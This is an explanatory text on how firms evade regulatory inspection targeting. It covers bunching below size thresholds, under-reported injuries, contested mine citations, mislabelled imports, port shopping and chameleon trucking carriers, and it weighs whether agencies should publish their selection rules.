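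Advisers can pool the experience of clients who each have little of their own. The average broker in Toamasina handled 173 declarations in half a year for 33 importers, or about five each. An importer that dealt with customs directly would have learned very little from five declarations. Many brokers had also worked for customs or hired people who had.

Importers may have benefited from the scheme without understanding it. Chalendard and colleagues found that importers with several brokers tended to give their riskiest shipments to the brokers with the most suspicious pairings. The importers may have known why, or just noticed that these brokers offered a better deal. So if an agency asks importers what they know about its selection rule, some who are successfully evading it could truthfully say they know nothing.

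What the inspected learn about targeting also stays useful longer when the rule stays the same. The six-day monitoring cycle dates from the 1970s, so local governments and factories had decades to get used to it. By contrast, employers did not visibly react to OSHA's cut-offs, which shifted and were not disclosed.

But changing the rule doesn't end the relationships between brokers and inspectors. When the pairings returned in Toamasina, brokers tended to get the same inspectors as before GasyNet took over. Once the IT staff had found a way around the new software, which took a few months, brokers and inspectors could resume their old relationships without having to build new ones.

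People put more effort into learning a rule, and using what they learn, when escaping it is worth more. This is awkward for an agency with an accurate risk score, because the people it most wants to inspect often have the most to gain from learning how it chooses. In Toamasina, half of the declarations in suspicious pairings could have yielded more than $20,000 in tax, compared with a quarter of the others.

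## Staying below a size threshold

If inspectors look harder at companies above a certain revenue, or at sites with more than a certain weight of a chemical, and the threshold is published in law, every company can work out which side it is on without a broker or an insider. A company slightly above the threshold may find it cheaper to get below it than to undergo the extra scrutiny. When many companies do this, more of them than expected end up just below the threshold. Economists call this excess "bunching", and they can measure it from ordinary records without inspecting anybody.

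### Counting the excess

Suppose a tax agency watches firms closely once their annual revenue passes 6 million. An analyst sorts firms into narrow revenue bands and counts the firms in each. Large firms are rarer than small ones, so the counts fall as revenue rises, and they fall smoothly away from the threshold. The analyst fits a curve to the counts outside the region around 6 million and uses it to predict the counts inside that region. The prediction for the range between 5.7 and 6 million is 1,000 firms, but the actual count is 1,300, an excess of 300.

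Those 300 firms came from above the line, where the counts should fall short of the curve by about the same number. The excess also indicates how far firms will go to stay below. If 1,000 firms normally fill a band 300,000 wide, there is one firm for every 300 of revenue, and 300 firms would normally fill a stretch 90,000 wide. In general,

width of the stretch ≈ B / g,

where B is the excess and g is the number of firms per unit of revenue that the curve predicts at the line. This assumes that every firm in the stretch moved. If 70% of the firms within reach of the line stayed where they were, the 300 must have come from a stretch of 90,000 / 0.3, or 300,000.

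The method assumes that the counts would have been smooth without the threshold. That assumption can fail if another rule starts at the same revenue, or if people like to report round numbers. The method also assumes that the missing firms moved below the threshold instead of closing. The economist Sören Blomquist and colleagues have pointed out that nobody observes what the distribution near the threshold would have been without it, so any measure of the response depends partly on the curve the analyst chose. One way around this is to compare people who face the threshold with similar people who don't, as *Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities* (2024) does for the French wealth tax.

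Even a perfect estimate of the excess of firms just below the threshold can't show whether they limited their sales or hid them. One firm on course for revenue of 6.2 million might turn away orders worth 250,000, while another fills the same orders for cash and leaves them out of its accounts. Both report 5.95 million.

### Spain's 6 million euro line

In 1995 the Spanish tax authority set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor firms with revenue above one billion pesetas, or about €6.01 million. Firms on both sides of the threshold pay the same tax rates and file the same information, including their purchases from and sales to each trading partner. But the unit has more auditors per firm, and its auditors are better qualified and more experienced. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018), the best-known study of a threshold for scrutiny, uses this difference to examine how firms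 respond to monitoring alone.

The data are 285,570 annual financial statements from 1995 to 2007, all from firms with revenue between about €3 million and €9 million. Spanish firms must file these statements with a public registry and repeat the figures in their tax returns, so they can't easily give the registry and the tax authority different figures.

Many firms report revenue just below the threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2017) estimate in an appendix that firms reduced their reported revenue by an average of about €121,000, or 2%, counting those that could have moved below the threshold but didn't. Their estimates imply that roughly two thirds of the firms just above the threshold stayed there, perhaps because hiding revenue was too much trouble or because the owners were honest. The firms that did move cut their reported revenue by at least €382,000 on average. The upper limit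 is about €520,000, because the number of firms at each revenue level returns to the fitted curve at €6.53 million.

The €121,000 estimate has a small statistical margin of error, but other reasonable choices of curve and excluded region give estimates from €106,000 to €151,000. The estimate in an earlier draft (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez 2015) was €94,000. The bunching itself is not in doubt, since it appears in all 13 years.

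Firms seem to have cared more about avoiding auditors than about getting a tax break. For part of this period, small companies paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower than large ones, up to a revenue limit that the government raised several times. Firms didn't bunch at that limit, except in 2004, when it coincided with the threshold for the Large Taxpayers Unit. The lower rate applied only to the first €90,000 or so of profit (later €120,000), so it saved a firm at most about €4,500 to €6,000 a year. That makes the lack of response a little less remarkable than Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez consider it.

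### Why a paper trail makes the line matter more

Extra auditors are most useful when they can check a firm's books against other records. If a metal workshop sells parts to a car maker, the car maker reports the purchase to claim back the value-added tax (VAT), and an auditor can compare the two firms' figures. A restaurant's customers mostly throw their receipts away, so even a skilled auditor has little to compare with the restaurant's books. The workshop therefore has a stronger reason than the restaurant to avoid the Large Taxpayers Unit.

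Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez tested this by dividing firms into 16 sectors and comparing each sector's average response with the share of its sales that goes to final consumers. The average response was €161,000 in transport and €138,000 in wholesale trade, where most customers are businesses, but €81,000 in retail and €95,000 in restaurants and hotels. Across the sectors, the response is about €7,000 smaller for every ten percentage points more of sales that go to consumers. With only 16 sectors this relationship is loose, but it remains when the researchers control for the number of employees and the value of fixed assets.

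Weak bunching can mean that firms have nothing to hide, or that they don't expect the closer scrutiny above the threshold to uncover what they hide. The weaker bunching among restaurants therefore doesn't show that they are more honest than workshops. They may well hide a larger share of their sales, both above and below the threshold.

### Hiding revenue or producing less

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez compared firms' spending with their sales to find out whether firms below the threshold were holding back production or hiding sales. A firm that holds back production is more efficient than the naturally smaller firms below the threshold, so it spends less on materials and wages for each euro of sales. A firm that hides sales still pays the full cost of making them, so its costs look high relative to its reported revenue. It may also inflate its purchases to reclaim more VAT, and pay some wages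 in cash to avoid payroll tax. Each behaviour would therefore cause a different jump at the threshold in average costs relative to sales.

| What firms below the line are doing | Materials as a share of revenue, going from below to above | Wages as a share of revenue, going from below to above |
|---|---|---|
| Producing less | Rise | Rise |
| Hiding revenue | Fall | Fall |
| Hiding revenue, inflating purchases and hiding wages | Fall | Rise |
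| Observed in the 2015 draft | Fall, from almost 80% to 78% | Rise, from 10% to 11% |

The pattern matches false reporting of both sales and costs, and it rules out lower production as the only explanation. Some firms may still have only produced less, since the averages combine all firms. The researchers do not treat the jumps as causal estimates, because the firms below the threshold chose to be there.

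Firms splitting into several companies could also explain at least part of the pattern. Materials in these accounts include services bought from other firms. If an owner moved some staff and customers into a second company and had the first company buy services from it, the first company's revenue and wages would fall and its purchases would rise. The Spanish tax agency has documented firms dividing themselves into several legal entities. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also cite Kazuki Onji's study of Japan, which found evidence of firms posing as several small ones to stay out of VAT.

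The gap in reported profit extends far beyond the firms near Spain's €6 million threshold. Taxable profit averaged about 5% of revenue below the threshold and 6% above it, even among firms too far from it for bunching to affect the figures. Spain probably lost more tax from monitoring all its smaller firms less closely than from a few larger firms staying below the threshold.

### Parcels under 800 dollars

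An importer can get below a value limit by dividing the goods. Until 2025, American law let a person receive up to $800 of imports a day free of tariffs and most customs fees. The limit had been $200 until March 2016. The law prohibited splitting a single order into shipments sent on different days, so a shop couldn't legally turn one $1,500 order into two parcels. But the shop could stop sending containers to an American warehouse and post each customer's purchase separately from abroad. Tariffs would apply to a $50,000 container of clothes but not to the same clothes sent in a thousand $50 parcels. ProPublica's *How Trump Tariffs Are Creating Jobs for Canadians* quotes Amy Magnus of the customs broker Deringer, who described companies "restructuring their business behaviors" to use the exemption.

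Parcel values bunch below the limit. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2024), in *The Value of De Minimis Imports*, obtained records from three express carriers covering about 350 million exempt shipments. They compared parcel values before and after the limit changed, using parcels passing through the United States to other rich countries as a control group. After the change, the number of parcels jumped just below $800 and dropped by 24% above it.

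This looks like evidence of splitting, but it probably isn't. The bunching remains when the researchers look only at parcels containing a single item, which nobody can split. They think foreign sellers cut their prices. A seller who would otherwise have charged $850 for a coat does better to charge $800, because the buyer then avoids the tariff and about $23 in fees. If so, the declared value is true and the customer has a cheaper coat. (A seller who charges $850 and declares $800 would produce the same bunching, though carriers and customs officers check for this and the penalties can be severe.)

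Most of the splitting would have left no bunching just below $800. About a billion exempt parcels worth $54.5 billion entered the country in 2023, an average of around $55 each, and a company that divides a container into $55 parcels has no reason to go near the threshold. The growth in parcels, from 110 million in 2012 to a billion in 2023, is better evidence of restructuring, but online shopping, simpler electronic filing and higher tariffs on Chinese goods all contributed to it. Bunching measures the response of people close to a threshold and can miss a much larger response by people who reorganise to get far below it.

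The United States ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and for the rest of the world on 29 August. *De Minimis as a Constraint on Retail Market Power* (Argente, Méndez and Van Patten, 2026) notes that the government continued the suspension in 2026. Splitting a commercial shipment no longer avoids the duty. When the exemption ended, many foreign postal services stopped accepting parcels bound for the United States because they had no means of collecting American duties. The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, reported that postal traffic to the United States on 29 August was 81% lower than a week earlier.

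Costa Rica, which dropped its $500 exemption in 2021, gives some idea of the longer-run effect. Argente and colleagues found that the value of goods consumers imported directly fell by about half. Local shops then faced less foreign competition and raised their prices. Abolishing a threshold removes the reason to stay below it, but honest small importers lose the exemption too, and customs has to process every parcel.

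### Chemical stocks just below the line

Chemical-safety law measures a site's size by the weight of the hazardous chemicals it holds. Under the European Union's Seveso Directive, a site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes it must also write a safety report and an emergency plan. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency requires a risk management plan from a site with more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine in one process. A standard "one-ton" container holds 2,000 pounds, so the requirement applies to a waterworks with two connected containers but not to one with a single container.

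Sites do reduce their stocks in response to such rules. The US Department of Homeland Security ran a security programme for sites holding more than set quantities of certain chemicals, until Congress let it lapse in 2023. The department told Congress that more than 3,000 facilities had removed, reduced or changed their holdings of those chemicals. Manufacturers of refrigeration equipment also advertise low-ammonia systems as a way to keep a cold store under the 10,000-pound threshold in American safety rules.

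Bunching is harder to measure in chemical stocks than in Spanish companies' revenue. Every Spanish company reports its revenue, but a site below a chemical threshold usually doesn't have to report its stock, so the records omit the sites where the excess would be. Bunching should be easier to measure at the Seveso Directive's upper threshold, because sites on both sides have to notify the authorities.

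Holding less of a dangerous substance can make a site much safer. The safety engineer Trevor Kletz put the principle as "what you don't have, can't leak". At Bhopal in India in 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant and killed thousands of people. The plant used the chemical only as an intermediate and could have stored far less.

The benefit is smaller if a plant cuts its stock but uses as much of the chemical as before. A plant that uses 100 tonnes of chlorine a year needs about six deliveries of 18 tonnes, or about eleven of 9 tonnes. With the smaller deliveries, the largest possible leak is smaller, but workers connect and disconnect hoses almost twice as often, and more lorries carry chlorine past people's homes. With only 9 tonnes on site, the plant also avoids the Seveso duties, which would have made an accident less likely.

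An owner can also stay below the threshold by dividing the stock. Three 9-tonne tanks in one shed can burn together, so they are as dangerous as a single stock of 27 tonnes. If the owner puts them in three different towns, the worst accident involves only 9 tonnes, but all three towns are at risk of an accident. Whether that is an improvement depends on how quickly the harm grows with the quantity involved. If each site is below the threshold, inspectors may not know that any of them exists.

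### Adding up the parts

The usual answer to splitting is to add the parts together before applying the threshold. The Seveso Directive does this for different substances with similar hazards on one site. If q is the quantity of each substance and Q is its threshold, the rules apply when

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1.

A site with 7 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 10) and 8 tonnes of bromine (threshold 20) scores 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so it is covered even though it is below both thresholds. American rules group together what could leak in the same accident, so they count tanks as one process if they are connected or close enough for one release to involve both.

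Every such rule has to stop adding somewhere, and that limit is where people will split next. The Seveso sum covers a site under one operator's control, so two companies on neighbouring plots with 8 tonnes of chlorine each can both stay outside the rules. Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit adds up the revenue of companies that file tax as a group, which requires one company to own at least 75% of another. It doesn't add up looser corporate groups, so two sister companies with revenue of €5 million each can both stay below the line. (Laws that count the computing used to train an AI model also have to decide which training runs to add together.)

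### Smaller steps and more than one measure

An agency can also make each threshold matter less by increasing requirements in steps. American customs applied the exemption to shipments worth up to $800, and required a simplified declaration for those up to $2,500 and a full one above that. Under the Seveso Directive, inspectors must visit sites above the upper threshold at least once a year and other covered sites at least every three years, unless the authority has its own programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

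Suppose closer scrutiny costs a firm €20,000 a year, and hiding revenue costs it 10 cents per euro hidden. With a single threshold, firms up to €200,000 above it would hide enough revenue to get below it, €100,000 on average. If the agency replaced the threshold with four steps that each cost a firm €5,000, only firms up to €50,000 above a step would hide revenue. With equal numbers of firms around each step, as many firms would hide revenue as before, but they would hide only €25,000 each on average, so the total would fall by three quarters. This calculation assumes that every euro costs the same to hide. If small amounts are much easier to hide, more firms would hide revenue with four steps than with one threshold, and the total may not fall.

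Another fix is to use several measures of size, since a firm that can disguise its revenue may find it harder to disguise its workforce. Spain requires a private audit of a firm's accounts if the firm meets two of three conditions for two years in a row: revenue above €4.75 million, assets above €2.4 million, and more than 50 employees. There is still a small excess of firms just below €4.75 million in revenue. It is smaller than the excess just below €6 million, but the two rules impose such different burdens that this is weak evidence on whether extra measures help.

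How the measures combine matters as much as how many there are. A firm that exceeds exactly two of Spain's three limits needs to get below only one of them, and will choose whichever is easiest to change. Doing so every second year may be enough. If the rule applied to firms exceeding any one limit, a firm would have to stay below all three to avoid an audit, but many more low-risk firms would be audited. Italy reverses the incentive by giving each small business its own revenue threshold and auditing it less if it reports revenue above that threshold. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) evaluates this scheme.

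## Altering the record that the score reads

A size threshold depends on one figure, but most risk scores draw on a longer record of injuries, violations or shipments, and the firms being scored supply much of that record themselves. They can leave out an injury, or dispute a violation for so long that it doesn't count. Some abandon their record by starting again under a new name.

### Injuries that never reach the log

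OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme, the one with the lottery, ranked workplaces by injury rates that came from employers' own logs. An employer has to log a work injury if it needs more than first aid. The main rate is

rate = N × 200,000 / H,

where N is the number of injuries in a year that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, and H is the number of hours that everyone at the site worked. (A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year.)

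A plant with 50 full-time employees and four such injuries has a rate of 8. If the manager leaves one out, the rate drops to 6, which can change the plant's place in the ranking. At a plant with 500 employees, the same omission lowers the rate by only 0.2.

Employers also have reasons unrelated to inspectors to keep their logs short. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) lists higher insurance premiums and lost contracts among these reasons. Workers may not report injuries because they fear discipline or because a report would lose their whole team a prize. GAO surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat injured workers. In 2008, 53% had felt pressure from company officials to play down an injury or illness, and 47% had felt it from workers. More than a third had been asked to provide inadequate treatment to keep an injury out of the log. One described a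 manager who took a worker from clinic to clinic until someone certified that first aid was enough.

It is hard to tell how much of this OSHA's targeting caused. As an earlier section explained, employers could hardly predict the cut-offs, and reported rates didn't bunch below them. This is good evidence that employers weren't aiming at a particular number, but much weaker evidence that they reported everything, because a manager who doesn't know the cut-off has a reason to keep the rate as low as possible. Employers did have some idea of where they stood. According to *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, OSHA wrote to every surveyed workplace whose rate was above a certain level (7, in the example given) to say that its rate was high by national standards.

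### Two kinds of check on the logs

Each year, OSHA audited the logs of about 250 workplaces from a survey population of about 130,000, or roughly one in 500. A contractor that analysed three years of these audits found that employers had recorded more than 90% of cases accurately.

However, the audits mostly compared the log with other documents the employer had supplied, such as medical records and accident reports. Interviews with workers were the only independent source, and inspectors held them in about half of the audits. The audits also took place about two years after the injuries, when many workers had left or forgotten the details. They would probably have missed an injury that a worker never reported or that a manager kept out of every file.

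Johnson and colleagues are more confident in the logs, citing a comparison with workers' compensation claims in Minnesota that found no systematic under-reporting to OSHA's survey. Other research suggests that employers report sudden injuries such as amputations fairly accurately, but often miss slower ones such as carpal tunnel syndrome. Under-reporting could also distort the OSHA trial, since a workplace that hid injuries after an inspection would look safer than it was. When the researchers excluded every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping, the estimated benefit of an inspection grew slightly, so hidden injuries probably don't explain the benefit.

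In 2009 OSHA started a programme to look for unrecorded injuries at workplaces that reported low injury rates despite being in dangerous industries, where omissions seemed most likely. More than half of the first sites inspected had unrecorded or wrongly recorded cases, according to OSHA's *Injury and Illness Recordkeeping National Emphasis Program* (2010).

That sounds incompatible with 90% accuracy, but the two figures count different things. Suppose each workplace has ten injuries a year and the employer gets each one right 93% of the time. The chance that a workplace has at least one error is then

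1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

So logs can be good enough for national statistics even when half of all employers break the record-keeping rules. Targeting depends on whether the errors are spread evenly across workplaces or concentrated at those with the most to hide.

OSHA suspected that under-recording was concentrated near the cut-off. In September 2010 it redirected its recordkeeping inspection programme to manufacturers reporting rates between 4.2 and 8, just below the level that would have put them on the primary inspection list. Fagan and Hodgson (2017), in *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses*, report that inspectors found violations at close to half of the sites over the whole programme. If they counted violations in the same way as the 2010 directive, the sites just below the cut-off were no worse than the low-rate sites inspected first, and may have been slightly better.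 Fagan and Hodgson conclude that under-recording was more likely at sites with lower reported rates. That fits general under-recording better than deliberate efforts to stay just below the cut-off.

*OSHA Job Safety Record Initiative Implodes* (2010), by PEER, a campaign group for public employees, called the first version of the programme badly designed and weakly carried out, although it had found widespread violations. The programme expired in February 2012. GAO had recommended that auditors always interview workers and find substitutes for those who had left, but later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

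The directive that took effect in May 2025 keeps one part of the repair. It lets OSHA select workplaces for inspection if their rates are high or rising, if their rates are markedly below their industry's average, or if they sent in no data. This makes it riskier to report a suspiciously clean record. An honest and unusually safe plant may also be inspected, which is unfair to the plant but lets OSHA distinguish it from one that underreports.

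Missing reports had been a large gap in the data. In 2019 OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might have failed to send their data, though some may not have been required to report. It mailed reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. GAO found that in almost two years OSHA had cited only 255 employers for not reporting, and that it had never evaluated whether its efforts improved reporting. An employer with a bad year to hide therefore ran little risk of being cited for not reporting.

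Scrutiny sometimes leads firms to report more of their own violations. Helland (1998) found this effect after inspections that detected violations, apparently because firms wanted to show the regulator that they were cooperating. A firm that inspectors already distrust may gain more by admitting violations than by reporting none.

### Disputing the record at American mines

Inspectors, not mine operators, write the violation records of American mines. An operator can still influence what counts, by contesting it.

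Since 1977 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) has been able to sanction mines for a "pattern of violations" that are "significant and substantial", meaning reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury. Once MSHA has notified a mine that it has a pattern, an inspector who finds another such violation within 90 days must order miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes it. Each further violation of this kind brings another order, until an inspection of the whole mine finds none. Since a closed section produces no coal, an order can cost the operator far more than a fine.

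MSHA took almost 13 years to write rules for the sanction, and the rules it issued in 1990 added restrictions that Congress hadn't asked for. MSHA would count only violations that had become final, meaning the operator had accepted them or lost its challenge. It would also normally warn a mine first and give it time to improve. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) reports that MSHA issued a single pattern notice in those 32 years, in 2008. The independent commission that hears mining disputes then modified some of the citations behind it, and MSHA didn't enforce the notice.

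How much an operator gains from contesting citations depends on which date the agency uses to count them. Suppose an agency counts final violations from citations issued in the past 24 months, and a mine receives two serious citations a month, or 48 over the period. If the operator contests half of them and each dispute takes 30 months, those 24 citations are too old to count by the time they become final, so the operator halves its count even if it loses every case. If the agency counted violations by the date they became final, contesting would delay the trigger but wouldn't remove the violations from the count.

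Before 2007 operators contested well under a tenth of their violations, but within a few years they were contesting about a quarter. Disputes became slow, and by early 2010 the commission had a backlog of about 16,000 cases. The timing suggests that operators also wanted lower fines, because MSHA had sharply raised them in 2007. An operator that contested a citation could hope for a lower fine and keep the violation off its record in the meantime, so the surge isn't evidence of how many operators were trying to avoid the sanction.

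### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. MSHA had issued 515 citations and orders there in 2009, including 48 orders withdrawing miners from parts of the mine because of the operator's serious negligence. Yet the mine wasn't under the pattern sanction and hadn't received a warning in the latest round.

According to the Department of Labor (2010), the warning did not arrive because MSHA's screening program wasn't counting final orders in the category "unpaid and uncontested; first demand letter sent". Eight of the mine's citations were in that category, and Massey had contested none of them. If the program had counted them, the mine should have gone forward for further consideration and would very likely have received a warning letter. Auditors later found other logic errors in the same program.

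Nobody can know whether a letter would have prevented the explosion. Claims Journal's *Computer Error Kept West Virginia Mine from Receiving Safety Warning* (2010) reports that the head of MSHA said the error had made no difference because the mine had improved even without the warning. That casts some doubt on the value of the warnings, as does the mine's earlier record. After MSHA sent it a warning in December 2007, the mine reduced its violations enough to avoid the sanction, but by 2009 they had risen again. Because the test that follows a warning is short, an operator can avoid the sanction by improving only temporarily.

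MSHA had also limited the number of mines it targeted because it didn't have the resources to follow up on them all, so even a correct count of final violations might not have led to action against every mine that qualified. After the inspector general warned about this limit in 2010, MSHA ordered an extra visit to every coal-producing mine it had left out because of it. MSHA's investigation of the explosion also found that Massey had kept two sets of books, and had recorded hazards in its internal set that it left out of the set inspectors could see.

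### Counting citations when inspectors write them

MSHA changed its screening criteria later in 2010, and the first round under the new criteria identified 13 mines, according to Insurance Journal (2010). It also began checking whether mines had left injuries out of their reports. Two former Massey mines, Randolph and Justice No. 1, had passed the 2010 screening. MSHA's auditors then found 24 injuries that the mines had not reported or had reported inaccurately, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA puts two former Massey mines on potential POV notice*. Those injuries had led to 1,125 lost workdays, an average of about 47 per injury. MSHA then warned both mines.

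In April 2011 MSHA successfully imposed the sanction for the first time, on two mines. The old rule about final violations was still in force, so poorer screening and a lack of will to use the sanction were evidently part of the reason MSHA had not done so before.

The rule changed in 2013. MSHA now counts citations and orders as inspectors issue them, whether or not the operator contests them, and no longer has to send a warning first. Operators objected that an inspector's mistake could now close part of a mine before a judge had reviewed it. This is a real drawback, since the commission does overturn some citations, and the operator can't recover the lost production when a citation is withdrawn. But under the old rule, miners bore the harm from court delays.

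MSHA used the new rule against several coal mines in late 2013, and some operators challenged it in court. Notices became rare again in later years, possibly because the threat of one was working. MSHA reported that the number of mines its screening flagged had more than halved between 2010 and 2012, but that drop came before the new rule took effect, and coal mining was shrinking for other reasons. The rule did clearly stop operators from delaying the sanction by contesting citations, though they still contest them to reduce their fines.

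### Goods under another name

A customs risk score depends heavily on the importer's declaration. PREDICT, the FDA's scoring system, needs information on what a food is, who made it and where it comes from, and an importer with a risky product can lie about any of these.

The economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei developed a way to detect such lies in 2004, in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*. They compared Hong Kong's records of what it exported to mainland China with China's records of what it imported from Hong Kong, product by product. For each product, they calculated

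gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China).

Honest differences in timing and valuation also produce gaps, but there is no obvious reason for those to follow Chinese tax rates. The actual gap was about 3% larger for every percentage point of tax on the product. It was also larger when similar products had lower taxes. This points to misclassification, because an importer can more easily pass off a product as one that looks like it, and gains from doing so only if that other product is taxed less.

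Fisman and Wei studied tax, not inspection, but changing a product code affects both. If inspectors use the code to decide which shipments to open, a mislabelled shipment will get the risk score of the harmless product the importer declared.

According to a US indictment, the Chinese exporter of the wheat gluten that poisoned American pets in 2007 had falsely declared it to the Chinese government as a kind of product that didn't need inspection before export. Nothing in the data revealed the false declaration, and investigators discovered it only after animals had died.

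There is more evidence for honey. The United States imposed duties of up to 221% on Chinese honey in 2001, and the FDA began to look more closely at it in 2002 after finding a banned antibiotic. Large quantities of honey then started to arrive from Asian countries that had exported little before. American prosecutors showed that much of it was Chinese. Traders had sent it through countries such as India and Malaysia and relabelled it, and had declared some as other sweeteners. Some shipments contained antibiotics that weren't allowed in honey. In 2013 the Justice Department charged five people and two American honey companies in a scheme that it said had avoided more than $180 million in duties.

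The main motive was surely to avoid the duty, but the false origin also misdirected food-safety checks. Laboratories can estimate a honey's origin from its pollen and trace elements, which an importer can't change by editing a form. Traders responded by filtering out the pollen. Prosecutions broke up some networks, but the incentive remained, and customs officers were still seizing relabelled Chinese honey years later. Better measures against origin fraud also do little to stop other kinds of fraud. When the European Commission's researchers tested 320 consignments of imported honey in 2021 and 2022, they suspected that 46% contained added syrup.

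### Choosing the port

An importer can change the place of entry without changing the label. If inspectors at one port refuse a shipment, the importer may try port shopping, which means taking the shipment to another port where staff don't know about the refusal or check less strictly.

Congress has legislated twice to stop importers from bringing refused food in through another port. A 2002 law treats food refused at one American port as adulterated if somebody offers it for import again, unless the importer can show that it meets the rules. The same law let the FDA require a mark on refused food. The FDA still hadn't completed the marking rule by 2011, so Congress told it to notify the customs authorities of every refusal in the meantime. This approach is sensible because it attaches the record to the food and not to the port, but it depends on officers recognising the shipment when it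 comes back, possibly under a different importer's name.

The European Union has a harder version of the problem, since its members share a tariff but run their own customs services. The European Court of Auditors warned in 2021 that uneven controls let dishonest importers choose the entry points with the fewest checks. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, had already documented this with Chinese clothes and shoes. When some countries started to stop shipments with implausibly low declared prices, the trade moved to British ports, where customs didn't apply the same price checks. OLAF estimated that the EU lost almost €2 billion in duties through Britain between 2013 and 2016, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Britain had failed to apply effective controls.

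A national customs service looking only at its own figures could have mistaken this for success, since suspicious shipments fell where checks were strict. Seeing the evasion required combining figures from different ports. British customs closed that route by introducing checks in October 2017, but closing a route in one country gives traders a reason to look for another elsewhere.

### Leaving the record behind

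A trucking firm can escape a bad safety record by registering under a new name. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which oversees American trucking and bus companies, scores firms on their crashes and on violations found in roadside inspections, and a newly registered firm starts with no record of either. Regulators call firms that do this chameleon carriers.

In the earlier example of Harrington's two groups, inspectors visited firms in the bad group often, and those firms complied because a clean inspection was the only way out. An owner who can instead leave the bad group by paying $300 to apply to FMCSA for new operating authority has little reason to comply in either group.

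The problem drew attention in August 2008, when a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 people. The bus's operator had taken over from a company that FMCSA had ordered off the road. GAO (2009) identified 20 bus companies that were probably reincarnations of banned ones. It found one new company operating from a shop that still had the old company's brochures on the counter.

In 2008 FMCSA began comparing new applicants with old violators, but only for bus companies and household movers, which made up about 2% of some 66,000 applicants a year. FMCSA couldn't say how many chameleons there were, because proving a case took an investigation and then a legal process, and it didn't have the staff to do this for every applicant.

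GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) used a cheaper method, searching registration data for new applicants that shared details with an older firm that had a motive to disappear, such as a history of safety violations. Truckinginfo's *FMCSA Urged to Step Up Effort Against Reincarnated Carriers* reported that the search found 1,136 suspects in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. The suspects made up under 2% of applicants, but 18% of them later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Some suspects may have been honest businesses that happened to resemble an older firm, so the true chameleons could be even more dangerous.

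### Matching old firms to new ones

FMCSA adapted GAO's method. *Implementation of Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers*, a report to Congress, gives the formula for comparing an applicant with each older firm:

score = (company name × officer name) + 2 × social security number + 2 × employer tax number + 2 × D&B number + phone + 0.5 × address.

In the simplest reading, each term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The two name terms are multiplied, so they add to the score only if both match, which avoids flagging every firm called Smith Trucking. A matching D&B number, which comes from a commercial business database, is strong evidence, but the application form doesn't require one and many new applicants don't have one.

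An owner who reapplies with the same social security number and phone scores 3. If the owner's cousin applies instead, with a new tax number but the same phone and yard, the score is 1.5. An honest newcomer who bought the yard and kept the phone line would also score 1.5, so a cut-off low enough to catch the cousin catches the newcomer too, and someone has to investigate both. If the cousin also gets a new phone and a different address, the score drops to 0.

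Such matching catches careless owners and makes evasion harder for the rest, but it hasn't ended the practice. *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers’ true colors* (2026), posted by Rep. Harriet Hageman's office, compares FMCSA's efforts to Whac-A-Mole. Congress still had no count of chameleon carriers in May 2026, when the House Transportation Committee (2026) proposed that GAO estimate how many are on the roads and how common they have been since its 2012 report.

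FMCSA could instead remove the advantage of being new by inspecting every new firm as often as it inspects known violators. An owner would then gain nothing by shedding a bad record. The economists Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this remedy in 2001 for online markets, where people can also change names easily. They found that distrusting newcomers can sustain cooperation but disadvantages honest newcomers. American trucking already has a mild form of this remedy, since new firms have to pass a safety audit after they start. Inspecting tens of thousands of applicants a year as often as repeat violators would take many more inspectors than FMCSA has.

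## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

Much of the gaming in the previous sections depended on people knowing or guessing what the agency looks at when it chooses whom to inspect. Tax agencies generally keep their selection rules secret, which may make such gaming harder. But secrecy has its own drawbacks, and an agency with few inspectors can sometimes deter more violations by announcing where it will look.

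### Five inspections for a hundred firms

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) worked out when an announcement helps. He considered whether schools should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover, and compared testing pupils to deterring speeding through policing.

In the first section's example, violating saves a firm 10,000 and getting caught costs it 100,000, so the break-even probability of inspection is 10%. Suppose an agency oversees 100 such firms and can make five inspections. If it keeps its choice secret, each firm faces a 5% chance of inspection and an expected cost of 5,000, and none complies. If it announces that it will choose all five from a list of 50 named firms, each firm on the list faces a 10% chance and complies. (At exactly 10% a firm is indifferent, so a cautious agency would name 49.) The other 50 firms learn that they won't be inspected,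 but they would have violated under secrecy too.

If the cost of getting caught rises to 250,000, the break-even probability falls to 4%, so a secret 5% chance is enough to make all 100 firms comply. An announcement would free half of them to violate.

| Cost of getting caught | Firms complying if the choice is secret | Firms complying if the agency names 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 50 |
| 250,000 | 100 | 50 |

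Lazear's advice for exams follows the same pattern. A school should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the exam requires, because they may give up if it could cover anything. But pupils who learn easily will study the whole subject if they don't know what is coming.

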